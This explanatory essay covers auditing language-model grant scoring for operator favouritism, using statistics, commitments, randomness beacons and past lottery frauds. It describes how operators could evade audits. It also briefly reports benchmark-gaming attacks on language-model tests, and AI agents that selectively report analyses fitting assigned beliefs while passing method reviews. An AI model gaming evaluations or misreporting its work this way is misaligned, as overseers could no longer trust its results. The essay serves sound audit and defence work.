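Camacho and Conover recomputed the scores in the Colombian records. For housing, utilities and education, the recomputed scores matched the recorded ones almost perfectly. On the demographic part, about 11% of people's scores did not match, mostly because of the income item. The person entering the data had to type that year's minimum wage into the software, and a wrong figure, entered by accident or on purpose, would have affected everyone in the batch.

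The check did catch some crude tampering. Four municipalities in one region recorded whole-number scores that the formula could not produce, all of them below the cut-off. Another 14,354 families, most of them in eight municipalities, had a total of zero, which was highly unlikely.

The recomputed scores had the same break at 47 as the recorded ones. In most places, whoever lowered the scores had changed the answers and let the software calculate the totals, so the recorded totals matched the false answers.

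An audit that only replays an AI model checks whether the stored input produces the recorded score, but it doesn't check the input itself. If the operator adds two strong paragraphs to a friend's stored proposal or deletes the last page of a rival's, the replay will still confirm the score. It will also confirm the result if the operator discarded four earlier runs or removed three competitors from the pool.

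The auditor therefore needs evidence from outside the operator's control. Applicants usually keep a copy of what they submitted, so the auditor can ask a random sample of them for their copies and compare these with the text that the model received. The sample should include unsuccessful applicants, since their files are more likely to have been damaged. In Colombia, the equivalent would have been to revisit a sample of the households. Searching for near-duplicates takes less work, and it found far more suspicious records there than recomputation did.

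Replaying a language model is also less exact than replaying a formula, because its scores vary from run to run. The auditor needs the same model version and prompt, and several new scores for each application. The winners' new scores will probably be a little lower on average even if the operator was honest, because some of them won through a lucky draw. A larger drop among the operator's friends than among other winners with similar recorded scores is more suspicious. If the operator scored each friend's application five times and kept the highest result, but scored everyone else's once, the friends' recorded scores would be too high by about 1.2 standard deviations of the normal variation between runs. That is too little to prove anything about one friend, but it might be noticeable across 20.

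### Comparing the winners with chance

Suppose 40 of the 1,000 applicants for 50 grants have some connection to the operator, such as a shared employer or a joint publication. A lottery would give them two grants on average (40 × 50/1,000). If they win six, an outsider may want to know how often a lottery would give them six or more.

The hypergeometric distribution gives the answer. It applies when someone draws a fixed number of winners from a pool without putting any back. The probability that exactly k of the 40 win is

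P(k) = C(40, k) × C(960, 50 − k) ÷ C(1,000, 50)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Adding up the results for six or more gives about 1.2%. Five or more would happen 4.4% of the time, and four or more 13% of the time.

However, the funder chose applications by score, not by lottery, and the operator's colleagues may simply be good at research. If their past record suggested that each had a 10% chance of a grant instead of 5%, we would expect four wins, and six or more would happen about 21% of the time. A fairer test compares the 40 with other applicants of similar quality, measured by something the operator could not influence, such as scores from outside reviewers. Even that comparison will be rough, because grant reviewers agree so little with each other.

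Results are easier to compare with chance when the organisation is supposed to choose at random. US federal appeals courts hear cases in panels of three judges, and legal scholars have long assumed that the courts form these panels at random. Chilton and Levy (2015), in *Challenging the Randomness of Panel Assignment in the Federal Courts of Appeals*, collected data on 10,364 panels from the twelve regional courts over five years. They then simulated a full set of random panels 100,000 times, giving each judge about the same share of the work as in reality, and compared the number of judges appointed by Republican presidents on the real panels with the average in the simulations.

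Four of the twelve courts differed from chance at the 10% significance level. The clearest case was the Ninth Circuit, where 505 panels had no Republican appointee but the simulations predicted 442. If all twelve courts had drawn their panels at random, four or more would have reached that level less than 3% of the time.

This result depends on how panels are counted. Chilton and Levy counted the same three judges again each time they sat in a new session, but some courts draw three judges once and keep them together for several days. Counting one draw three times makes chance variation look more significant than it is. When the researchers removed repeats within a week, 6,675 panels remained and only two courts stood out. Two or more would do so by chance 34% of the time. They prefer their first count because a court's decision to keep some judges together for longer may itself be non-random.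 That is reasonable, but the overall evidence is clearly weaker than the 3% figure suggests.

Selection can also depart from randomness for legitimate reasons. When assigning judges to panels, courts have to work around holidays, illness and conflicts of interest. Levy interviewed 35 judges and senior administrators and concluded that strictly random selection is "a myth", according to an abstract quoted in the blog post *Are panels really random?* (2017). A rule that allowed only one semi-retired judge per panel could shift the panels' political balance without anyone intending it, if most such judges were Republican appointees.

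In the 1960s Elbert Tuttle, chief judge of the Fifth Circuit, deliberately arranged panels so that each had at least two liberal judges, according to the law firm Wiggin's *How fair are appellate panel selections*. He wanted to ensure that the Supreme Court's rulings against segregation took effect. A table of panel assignments could not show whether they came from that motive or from a scheduling rule that happened to have the same effect.

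### Tests chosen after the result

People often look for bias after they have lost. Wiggin describes a coalition that challenged the Ninth Circuit's panel selection on statistical grounds after the court ruled against it in a same-sex marriage case. The losing side is entitled to check, but it can choose which pattern to test after seeing the results.

An early draft of the appeals-court study had a similar problem with multiple tests. It used twelve tests on each court and treated a court as suspicious if any result was significant at the 10% level. Corrigan-Gibbs and Winstein (2014) pointed out in *Some of the math in the November 8, 2014 draft* that, if the tests were independent, a random court would fail at least one up to 72% of the time (1 − 0.9¹²). On average, more than eight of twelve random courts would look suspicious, and the draft had found seven. The published article uses one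 main test per court.

A disappointed grant applicant could easily make the same mistake. A winner can be connected to an operator in many ways, including a shared university, supervisor, co-author, home town or former employer. Someone who checks 20 such links at the 5% level has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" link in an honest call, if the links are independent. An investigator would do better to write down which connections count before the winners are known. An unexpected pattern in one call can still be treated as a lead and tested on the next.

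### Small favours and careful operators

Most of these tests are poor at detecting a few favours. In the example with 40 connected applicants, suppose the selection is otherwise like a lottery, and the operator replaces some unconnected winners with connected applicants who had lost. The table gives the chance of ending up with at least five connected winners, which roughly meets the usual 5% standard of evidence, and the chance of ending up with at least six.

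| Favours by the operator | Five or more connected winners | Six or more connected winners |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 1% |
| 1 | 13% | 4% |
| 2 | 32% | 13% |
| 3 | 61% | 32% |
| 4 | 88% | 61% |

In 87% of cases, the weaker standard fails to detect an operator who does one favour. Lowering the threshold to four winners would catch more favours, but it would also wrongly flag an honest operator in 13% of calls.

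More data makes favours easier to detect if the same operator keeps doing them. Over ten calls of the same size, with 40 connected applicants in each, a lottery would produce about 20 connected winners in total. One favour per call would raise that to 30, and a test at the 5% level would detect the difference roughly 70% of the time. Funders could learn more by pooling several years of results than by examining each call separately. Pooling does not help the applicants who lost a grant in the first year, and it fails if the operator changes jobs or does only one favour in a career.

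Operators who know about the tests can evade them. They can spread their friends' scores across the 80s so that they don't pile up at the cut-off. They can edit the inputs and let the model calculate a score that any replay will reproduce. They can also choose a prompt that favours a friend's research topic. That raises the scores of everyone working on the topic, whether or not they know the operator, so there is no break at the cut-off and perhaps no excess of connected winners.

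For these reasons, a clean result is weak evidence that nobody intervened. Fitzgerald (2024) reran 45 density tests with data from 36 published studies to see how large a break each could rule out. In over 44% of them, the data could not exclude a 50% upward jump at the cut-off. Fitzgerald recommends testing directly whether any break is too small to matter, which puts the burden of proof on the person who says there was no manipulation. A small funder will often have too few applications near the cut-off to meet that burden.

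A clean result is even weaker evidence that the operator had no discretion. An operator who could have rewritten the list but chose not to leaves the same scores and winners as one who was locked out of the system. And if two of the 40 connected applicants win, as expected, the operator may still have arranged both grants. A fair lottery would give none of the 40 a grant about 12% of the time, and arranging two grants would then bring the total up to the expected number.

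## Calculating how much influence the remaining choices allow

Tests on the results can miss a careful operator's influence. Another approach is to count the choices the recorded rules leave open, which anyone can do before the first application arrives. The count gives an upper limit on how unlikely an outcome the operator could bring about, and on how much luck could add to a favoured applicant's score.

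### Bits of choice

An operator with N permitted options can produce at most N different results. Suppose the funder's rules allow four models, five prompts and three cut-off rules (such as one ranking for everyone or separate rankings by subject). Suppose the rules also let the operator run each combination up to ten times and keep any of the results. That makes 4 × 5 × 3 × 10 = 600 options.

A *bit of choice* is a choice between two options, so a choice among N options amounts to log₂ N bits. For 600 options, that is about 9.2 bits. Bits add when the numbers of options multiply, so this total is the sum of 2 bits from the models, 2.3 from the prompts, 1.6 from the cut-off rules and 3.3 from the reruns.

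Choosing any 50 winners from 1,000 applications would take about 282 bits, so an operator with 9.2 bits has far too few to choose the list freely. But bits measure the number of possible results, not how much is at stake. Breaking the earlier tie for nine places takes 17.4 bits and affects only nine grants, while deciding whether to accept the list or cancel the call takes one bit and affects all 50.

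### The union bound

Suppose an outcome has a probability of at most e under each option. The operator can bring it about only if at least one option produces it. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, because the sum counts any overlap more than once. So

P(at least one option produces the outcome) ≤ N × e

The chance that at least one option produces a given outcome is at most the sum of the chances under each option, a rule called the union bound. With 600 options, an outcome that has a 1-in-10,000 chance under each is therefore at most 6% likely to occur under at least one. This limit holds even if the options aren't independent, while the formula for repeated runs, which gives 5.8% here, is valid only if they are. If all 600 options always gave the same result, the chance would still be 1 in 10,000.

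The bound is useful for a weak application that almost never wins, but not for one near the cut-off. If the operator's friend wins in 30% of runs, N × e is 180, which is no limit at all because a probability can't exceed 1.

It can also correct the comparison of the winners with what chance would produce. The table again uses the 40 applicants connected to the operator and shows how their chances in a lottery change if the operator can choose among several options after seeing the winners.

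| Connected winners | One fixed option | At most, with 24 options | At most, with 600 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | 1.2% | 29% | No limit |
| 7 or more | 0.27% | 6.4% | No limit |
| 8 or more | 0.05% | 1.2% | 30% |
| 9 or more | 0.008% | 0.2% | 4.7% |

Six connected winners look suspicious if the operator had no choice of configuration. If the operator could choose among 600 configurations, an investigator would need to see nine connected winners before ruling out a lucky configuration at the usual 5% level. This calculation assumes that connected applicants do no better than in a lottery under any single configuration. If one of the prompts suits the operator's research field, their true chances are higher.

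The union bound is too pessimistic when many options give similar results. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) uses *ImageNet*, a large set of photographs for testing image-recognition programs. It calculates that, by the union bound, 50,000 test images are enough to measure the accuracy of 257,397 programs with 95% confidence that every measurement is within one percentage point. Accounting for how often the programs make the same mistakes significantly raises the number of programs the images can measure this accurately. Five paraphrases of one prompt may similarly give an operator much less influence than five unrelated options would, but someone has to measure the overlap before relying on it.

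### A lottery with countable choices

The cryptocurrency network Ethereum is a rare case in which outsiders can count an operator's choices exactly. Participants earn a reward for adding a block of transactions to the shared record, and the software repeatedly assigns 32 turns to do this by lottery. A participant's chance of getting each turn is proportional to their stake, the amount of currency they have deposited.

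The participants generate the random number for the draw together. Each one who takes a turn mixes in a value that they can't change and nobody else can predict. They can also skip the turn, which leaves their value out and forfeits the reward. Someone who holds the last k turns before a draw can work out the result of every combination of taking and skipping them and pick the best of 2ᵏ draws, which gives them k bits of choice.

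*Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum* (Alpturer and Weinberg, 2024) calculates how much a participant could gain from the best possible strategy. A participant with 10% of the stake could get 10.19% of the turns, and one with 20% could get 20.68%. The gain is small because the participant loses any turn it skips and the opportunity is rare. A participant with 10% of the stake holds both of the last two turns before a draw only about once in 100 draws.

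A grant funder's operator has neither obstacle, since a rerun takes few resources and is possible in every funding call. The incentive to manipulate can also change while the number of options stays the same. *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV* (Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg, 2026) found that manipulation is more profitable if part of a skipped reward carries over to the next turn, or if several turns in a row are worth more than the same number of separate turns. It also found that large enough penalties for skipping the last turns could make honest behaviour almost as profitable as any alternative.

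### How much luck can add to a score

The union bound applies to outcomes that either happen or don't. For scores, *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou, 2016) proves a limit on how much selection can inflate a result on average.

Suppose the operator wants a friend to finish as far above the cut-off as possible. The operator looks at the friend's margin under each option and picks one. The theorem is

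|E[φ_T − μ_T]| ≤ σ√(2I)

- T is the option the operator picks.
- φ_T is the friend's margin under that option, as it came out.
- μ_T is the margin that the same option would give on average over many repetitions. The difference φ_T − μ_T is therefore the luck in the chosen result.
- E means the average over many repetitions of the whole process, including the operator's choice.
- σ is the size of the noise in each margin. Extreme values must be no more common than under a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
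- I is the mutual information between the choice and the margins, which measures how strongly the choice depends on the noise. The unit is the nat, equal to about 1.44 bits.

The choice has only N possible values, so the mutual information I is at most ln N. For 600 options, that is 6.4 nats (9.2 bits). If the noise is 3 points, the limit on influence is 3 × √(2 × 6.4), or about 10.7 points.

The proof compares an option's margins when the operator picks it with its margins in general. If the operator tends to pick it when noise has raised its margin, its average margin in those cases is higher by some amount Δ. Raising the mean of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ by Δ takes at least Δ²/(2σ²) nats of information. Averaging this bound over the options and rearranging gives the theorem.

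The limit is fairly close to what an operator could achieve in the worst case. If the noise in all 600 margins were independent and the options were equally good, the highest margin would be about 9.3 points too high on average. The error can exceed the limit by luck on a single occasion, but if the noise follows a bell curve, the union bound gives at most a 5% chance that any of the 600 margins is more than 11.3 points above its own average.

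If the operator chooses without seeing any results, the choice can't depend on the noise, so I and the limit are both zero. This happens if the funder draws the configuration by lot, tunes its prompts only on last year's applications, or commits to a choice before anyone has scores.

Some choices people make after looking at the data are also harmless. Russo and Zou give the example of picking the measurements that vary most and then reporting their averages. This introduces no bias if the data follow a bell curve, because the variation in a sample is then independent of the error in its average. Picking the configuration with the fewest failed runs would be equally safe if failures were unrelated to who was winning.

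The limit also falls when one option is clearly ahead, because noise then rarely changes the choice. Suppose the operator would pick the same option in 90% of repetitions, with the other 10% spread evenly over the remaining 599 options. Then I is at most 0.96 nats, and the limit falls from 10.7 points to 4.2.

### Real differences between options

The theorem compares the chosen result with the same option's average, so it does not cover real differences between options. If the friend's average margin is −4 points with one prompt and +5 with another, switching from the first to the second gains nine points on average, without relying on chance. Such differences were large between some models in earlier measurements, and they can raise the total gain well above 10.7 points.

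This distinction applies to the dispute over private testing on Chatbot Arena. If each score has a standard error of 11 points, as estimated earlier, the theorem implies that luck adds at most 11 × √(2 × ln 10), or about 24 points, on average when one of ten variants is chosen. Most of the 100-point gain that Singh and colleagues simulated would therefore have to come from real differences between the variants.

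### Showing the operator less

Operators need some feedback to notice faults, but they rarely need to see the names and scores of likely winners. Limiting feedback is one of the methods of adaptive data analysis, which studies what happens when people choose their next analysis after seeing the results of earlier ones on the same data.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) extends the union bound to choices that depend on earlier answers. If an operator has received only k yes-or-no answers, there are at most 2ᵏ sequences of answers they could have seen. An operator following a fixed strategy can therefore reach at most 1,024 different choices after ten answers, even if they can write any prompt they like. If an outcome has a 1-in-10,000 chance under each choice, the operator's chance of getting it is then at most about 10%.

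Dwork and colleagues also designed a "reusable holdout", a set of test data that analysts can query only through a program. If a result on the analyst's own data also holds on the hidden data, the program confirms that it holds with a single bit. Otherwise it returns the result from the hidden data with noise added.

Russo and Zou's theorem can be used to calculate how much such noise helps. Suppose the funder's software adds random noise with a standard deviation of 6 points to every margin it shows, on top of the 3 points already there. If both kinds of noise follow a bell curve, each look provides at most ½ ln(1 + 3²/6²), or 0.11 nats, of information. After ten looks the total is at most 1.1 nats, and the limit on luck is about 4.5 points, however many options there are. The added noise also makes it harder for an honest operator to tell which configuration works better.

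Entrants in machine-learning contests on the website Kaggle submit answers to a hidden test and see their score, and some then adjust their next entry to suit the quirks of that test. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a ranking method that shows a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set step, and rounds it to the nearest step. Otherwise the entrant sees the old score again. With a step of one percentage point, the displayed score can change only about 100 times, no matter how many entries someone submits. The proof that this method works relies on counting the bits needed to record when the score changed and to what.

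Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder against an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject. The attacker submits many random lists of yes-or-no answers, keeps those that happen to get more than half right, and then answers each question by majority vote among the lists kept. Under Kaggle's ordinary scoring, the final entry scored far better than guessing on the 4,000 answers used for the public ranking, but no better on 8,000 other answers. The Ladder's scores were only slightly too favourable, even after they adapted the attack to it. When they applied the Ladder to 1,785 entries from a real contest, the ranking hardly changed, so it would have had little effect on honest contestants.

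*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) derives a limit on score inflation that grows roughly with the square root of the total number of feedback bits, so four times as much feedback roughly doubles the limit. A contestant can also get around the Ladder by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

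Showing several scores instead of one also weakens the protection. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) attacked four language-model tests with five to ten criteria each. In one version, the attacker saw a new score only when the overall average set a record. In the other, the attacker saw an entry's separate scores unless an earlier entry had matched or beaten it on every criterion. The attacker came first on the reused test data, but not on fresh data, in 49% of trials with the single score and 95% with the separate scores. These attacks used thousands of entries, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem occurs in ordinary development.

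A funder could apply the same idea by showing the operator only whether a run finished and how many scores are missing. If the operator needs to compare configurations, showing an overall measure of quality on old applications would allow much less favouritism than showing separate scores for originality, feasibility and value on current applications.

### A million innocent-looking procedures

Counting N is the weakest step in these calculations. The best demonstration comes from cryptography, where standards contain fixed numbers that everyone's software uses. Someone who secretly knew that some numbers were weak could put one into a standard. To rule this out, some standard-setters apply a published procedure to a well-known constant, such as π or e. They call the result "verifiably pseudorandom", and it looks as though nobody could have chosen it.

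In *How to manipulate curve standards*, Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2014) showed that someone could get a result they wanted by choosing among plausible procedures. They decided in advance that a number of 128 hexadecimal digits had to contain the pattern BADA55, which stood in for a secret weakness. A random number of that length contains it with a probability of about 1 in 136,000 (roughly 2⁻¹⁷). They then listed about a million (2²⁰) natural-sounding procedures for generating the number and tested them in a few hours on a computer cluster.

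N × e is also the average number of successes to expect, which here is about eight. Bernstein and colleagues found the pattern in quite a few of the procedures and wrote one up with a sensible reason for each step. The million came from multiplying a handful of technical details:

| Choice in the procedure | Versions tried |
|---|---|
| Which constant to start from, or its reciprocal | Almost 34 |
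| Which standard function scrambles the digits | 10 |
| Where to put a counter, and how long to make it | 9 |
| How to derive a second number from the first | 8 |
| How long the input should be | 6 |
| Which order to store the bytes in | 2 |
| Where in the constant to start reading | About 2 |
| Whether to round or cut off the last digit | About 1.5 |

The last figure is below two because rounding and truncating a number sometimes give the same result. The researchers left out other choices that would have raised the total above 2³⁰, or about a billion.

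Bernstein and colleagues report that people who see one such procedure find it "extremely difficult to envision the entire space of possible procedures". They typically notice a few of the choices and can't believe there could be a million combinations. The researchers base this on their experience, not on an experiment. Their paper is a satire written as advice to a saboteur, and it does not try to establish whether anyone sabotaged a real standard. But the enumeration is solid evidence that a procedure can look fixed while leaving its author about 20 bits of choice.

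They also published a second procedure that produces the same pattern. With only one procedure, a reader might suspect that they had generated a few numbers, noticed an amusing string and then pretended it had been the target. An investigator who finds a striking pattern among a funder's winners faces the same suspicion.

The funder's menu of 600 options could be just as incomplete. It leaves out whether the model sees the reference list, whether the operator combines scores by mean or median, and which program converts the PDFs. Eleven overlooked choices with two options each would raise N from 600 to about 1.2 million. The union bound on a 1-in-10,000 outcome would rise from 6% to over 100%, so it would no longer limit the probability. The limit on luck would rise much less, from 10.7 points to 15.9, because it depends on the square root of the logarithm of N. An undercount therefore weakens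 a claim that an outcome was improbable far more than it weakens a claim about average inflation.

### Choices that depend on earlier results

N should count every prompt the operator could have chosen in response to the noise, so it may be larger than the number of runs in the log. If the operator fixed ten prompts before seeing any results, N is ten. But an operator who rewrites the prompt after each result might have written quite different prompts if the results had been different, and those unwritten prompts count too.

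*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) asks researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried during development, as well as the final settings. In a simulation, Vaccaro combined a few ordinary choices into 2,430 ways of testing whether language models' estimates drift towards a number they were just given. Depending on the combination, a researcher could report drift towards the number, no drift, or drift away from it.

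Examining the final configuration is a poor substitute for such a history. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents assigned different beliefs tried many analyses and tended to report the ones that fitted those beliefs. Many of the reports still passed a review of their methods.

If an AI agent made the choice, it may be possible to do without N. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, reset the agent and run it again on many random subsets of the data. They then calculate a *selection multiplier*, λ:

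λ = (how often the agent picks the analysis when its result looks favourable) ÷ (how often it picks the analysis overall)

Suppose there is no real effect, and a fixed analysis would give a result this favourable with probability p. If the agent picks the analysis, that probability becomes λ × p. In one test, λ was 2.42 even though the model GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search. At that value, a result that seemed to have a 2% probability would have a 4.8% probability.

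The correction reduced the rate of false findings in simulations to nearly the intended 5%. It requires many reruns and covers only the agent's own choices under fixed instructions. A human operator who has seen the list of winners can't forget it and choose again, so for people the only option is to count the choices open to them.

### When the limit is worth calculating

A limit is most informative when the rules specify all the operator's options: named model versions, the full text of every permitted prompt, a maximum number of runs and a fixed candidate pool. Fixing the pool matters because choosing the candidates can create more options than all the other choices. An operator who may accept or reject each of 30 doubtful files has 2³⁰ options, or about a billion, from that choice alone.

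The outcome in question should also be rare under every option. The union bound can show that a lucky choice among 600 options is unlikely to have given nine grants to the operator's connections, but it can't rule out that the choice helped a friend who came 48th, because a result near the cut-off is too easy to change. If the funder can run every configuration on the menu, the actual lists of winners will be more informative than any bound.

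For scores, the funder can compare the limit with how closely applications are packed around the cut-off. With about 20 applications at each point, as in the earlier example, 10.7 points cover more than 200 applications, so the limit is too loose to reassure many people. Averaging several scores per application tightens it more than removing options does:

| Number of options | Limit with one score per application | Limit with the average of ten |
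|---|---|---|
| 24 | 7.6 points | 2.4 points |
| 600 | 10.7 points | 3.4 points |
| 1.2 million | 15.9 points | 5.0 points |

With 24 options and ten scores per application, luck could move an applicant past about 50 others on average, instead of more than 200. These figures assume that the ten scores vary independently. Averaging also doesn't remove the advantage from a prompt that really favours the friend's topic. To limit that advantage, the funder has to offer the operator fewer models and prompts, or have the choice made before anyone can know whom it will help.

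## Fixing the choices before the result can be known

Publishing a choice early is the simplest way to settle it before anyone can know whom it will help. In *preregistration*, researchers deposit a dated plan in a public registry before they collect or open their data. The plan includes their hypothesis, measurements and statistical test, so readers can later compare it with the analysis. A funder could likewise publish its model version, prompt and cut-off before a call for proposals opens.

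Preregistration constrains only the choices that the plan specifies. A plan to use "a leading language model" leaves the operator free to pick the model later. The date on a plan shows only when someone posted it, and the operator may already have tried out prompts on the applications by then.

Thomas and colleagues propose that researchers who study language models preregister their analysis for the next model before its developer releases it, so that they can't test prompts on it first. A funder could similarly promise to use the first new version that a named supplier releases after the closing date, although it wouldn't know in advance how well that version scores proposals.

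If a funder publishes the exact prompt before a competition, applicants can run their drafts through the same model and revise them until the score goes up. Keeping the prompt secret prevents this, but it also prevents outsiders from recomputing scores, as happened when Colombia hid its second poverty formula. With a *commitment*, a funder can keep the prompt secret during the call and prove afterwards that the prompt never changed.

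### How a commitment works

A commitment is a published value that fixes a choice without revealing it. The usual tool is a *hash function*, which turns a file of any length into a short string called a hash. The common hash function SHA-256 produces 64 hexadecimal digits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. The funder publishes the hash of its rules before the call and the rules themselves afterwards. Anyone can then hash the rules and check that the result matches the published hash.

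To cheat, an operator would need two sets of rules with the same hash. The best known general method of finding such a pair for SHA-256 takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or roughly ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts per second. But researchers have broken the older MD5 function so thoroughly that an operator could prepare two files with the same MD5 hash and later reveal whichever one they preferred.

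A plain hash does not hide a choice that people can guess. If the funder commits to a whole-number cut-off between 0 and 100, a curious applicant can hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matches. The funder therefore adds a long random value, r, and publishes

commitment = hash(r, rules)

Guessing the rules is no longer enough, because the applicant would also have to guess the 256 random bits in r. The funder keeps r secret until it releases the rules and r together. Adding r doesn't let the funder cheat, because to substitute different rules it would still have to find an r that produces the same hash with them.

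A commitment proves that the funder had these rules when it published the hash. The publication date must be reliable, so the funder can print the hash in a newspaper or an official gazette. The commitment does not prove that the funder followed the rules, and other methods are needed to show that the committed model is the one that ran.

### Randomness from outside

Rules may also use random numbers to break ties or to generate the model's answers. Software usually produces random numbers from a short starting value, the *seed*, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. An operator who picks the seed can try thousands in private and keep the one that favours a friend, so the seed has to come from a source the operator doesn't control.

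The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, uses public events to randomly select the ten voting members of its nominations committee from a list of volunteers each year. *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (Eastlake, 2004) describes the method, at a time when there were around 100 volunteers a year. The administrator first publishes a numbered list of volunteers and names future sources of random numbers, such as government lotteries on a given date. Once those numbers come out, anyone can join them into one string and hash it. In Eastlake's worked example with 25 volunteers, dividing the first hash by 25 leaves a remainder of 16, which selects the 17th person on the list. A second hash, divided by 24, selects one of those remaining, and so on. Anyone can repeat a draw on a public web page, the *IETF NOMCOM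 Selection Calculator*.

Eastlake's procedure always sorts lottery numbers, because some reports list them in the order of the draw and others by size. Without that rule, an administrator could choose among the 720 possible orders of six numbers to get the committee they liked best. Eastlake also advises against using stock prices, because mergers, suspended trading and changes in rounding have caused disputes about the right figure. The last source to appear should supply much of the randomness. Otherwise, someone with slight influence over it could work out in advance which value would help them.

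*Randomness beacons* publish new random numbers at regular intervals, so users don't have to wait for a lottery. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched one in 2013. It posts 512 random bits every minute, more than enough to pick any 50 of 1,000 applications. As NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* explains, each output has a time stamp, a signature and a hash of the previous output. NIST therefore could not alter an old value without changing all the later ones, which anyone with a copy would notice.

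Users still have to trust NIST on some points. NIST's *A Reference for Randomness Beacons* uses the word "promises" for the parts of the procedure that outsiders can't verify, such as mixing the output of at least two generators. An insider might also learn a value before its release. The newer format lets NIST add an unpredictable outside value from time to time, which proves that nobody calculated the later outputs before that value existed.

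The beacon drand divides this trust among the members of the League of Entropy, a group that was running 23 computers in 2023 (drand, 2023). The members produce each value by jointly signing the number of the round, and a minimum number of them have to take part. Only one signature is valid for each round, so they can't choose among several values, and anyone can check the result against the group's public key. Cloudflare, one of the members, said in an interview with drand (2021) that users therefore only have to trust that fewer than this minimum are corrupt. If enough members conspired, they couldn't change a value, but they could calculate future values early and tell an operator.

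A *verifiable random function* gives a similar guarantee with only one key holder. The holder publishes a public key and keeps a secret one. For any input, the secret key produces a single random-looking output and a proof that it is correct, which anyone can check with the public key. Only the holder can predict the output, which is dangerous if the holder is also the operator. If the input were the list of applications, the operator could add or remove doubtful applications until the output favoured a friend. An outsider should therefore hold the secret key, or the input should be something that nobody can predict when the holder publishes the public key.

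### A protocol for the 50 grants

The funder with 1,000 applications can combine these tools as follows.

| Step | What the funder does | Influence it removes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Close the pool | At noon on the closing day, publishes the number of applications and one hash that covers them all | Adding, dropping or editing applications later |
| 2. Commit to the configuration | Publishes a commitment to the model version, prompt, text preparation, sampling settings, number of scores to average, cut-off at 50th place and tie rule | Choosing any of these after seeing who wins |
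| 3. Fix the runs | States that there will be one run, what counts as a failure, and what happens to an application that gets no score | Rerunning the system and keeping the preferred result |
| 4. Name the seed | Names one future beacon value by its number, and a substitute in case it never appears | Trying out seeds in private |
| 5. Run | Runs the system once the value appears, and saves every output | Delaying the run until circumstances suit |
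| 6. Publish | Releases the rules, r, the seed, all scores, all failures and the list of winners, and allows a week for complaints | Hiding a departure from the earlier steps |

The single hash in the first step comes from a Merkle tree. The funder hashes each application together with its own random value, then hashes the results in pairs and repeats until one hash remains. Each applicant receives the random value for their file and about ten of the intermediate hashes, which let them check that their exact text is in the pool without seeing anyone else's.

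In the fifth step, the software makes a separate seed for each score by hashing the beacon value with the application's hash and the score's number. If it assigned seeds in file order, an operator could reorder the files to give a friend a lucky seed. The beacon value can also break ties. In the earlier example of 20 applications tied for nine places, giving the grants to the nine with the lowest hashes would leave only one possible list.

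With a fixed seed and identical software, a second run should give the same scores, so an operator would gain nothing by rerunning the system. But many commercial model services do not guarantee identical answers across runs. A funder that uses such a service has to rely more on its own promise to run the system once, and on records that someone else keeps.

The second, third and fourth steps should come before the first whenever possible. An operator who can read the applications before committing to a prompt can choose one that favors a particular application. If the funder has to write the rules late, it should keep the files locked until it has published the commitment.

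### The visa lottery and Hot Lotto

The US diversity visa lottery had fixed rules, but a late software change broke them. Each year the State Department offers 50,000 visas to people from countries that send few immigrants. For 2012 it received almost 15 million applications. The regulations required the department to number applications as they arrived and then have a computer randomly order them within each region.

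In November 2010, after the first applications had arrived, State Department managers dropped the commercial program that had selected diversity visa winners for years and had a contractor write a new one. Geisel (2011), in *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process*, found that the tests covered only the regional limits and the total number of winners. The department's independent checking team had no part in the work.

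The State Department's new program for the diversity visa lottery did not shuffle the applications. It took them almost exactly in the order they had arrived, so 98% of the winners had applied on the first two days of a thirty-day period, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Smirnov v. Clinton* (2012). About 22,000 people had already seen that they had won when the department took down the results. The department voided the results and drew again, and most of the people who had sued to keep their places were not selected in the second draw. The court upheld the new draw because it found that giving the first winners their places back would be at least as unfair to the second set of winners.

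Committing to the program and using a public seed would not have prevented this mistake. Outsiders who reran the faulty program would have got the same faulty list. Running the program with two different seeds and comparing the winners would have been an easy way to catch it.

A group of computer scientists and lawyers later worked out how the State Department could prove that the lottery was fair. Publishing the software would not be enough, because it took its random numbers from the computer's operating system and nobody could reproduce them. Publishing the applications would expose people who want to keep their plans private, and some winners might face reprisals from neighbours who suspect that they won by helping the US government. Under the proposed design, the department would publish commitments to its software and to the applications, and then take the seed for its random numbers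 from a public ceremony. It would also publish a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that the committed software and applications produce the announced winners without revealing the software or the applications.

The design does not easily prevent fake applicants. An insider could add fake entries before the pool closes and give a winning one to a friend. A grant funder can make this harder by having each applicant's university confirm the application before the deadline.

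In the Hot Lotto fraud, the insider instead learned the likely results in advance. Eddie Tipton, information security director of the Multi-State Lottery Association, wrote the software that drew the numbers for Hot Lotto, which the association ran in 14 US states and Washington, D.C. The software was supposed to take its seed from a Geiger counter's radiation readings. Tipton added a few lines of code that substituted a predictable seed on three dates in non-leap years, if the draw fell on a Wednesday or Saturday. Those draws had only a few hundred possible results instead of 10,939,383, according to a New York Times article republished by Artful Living.

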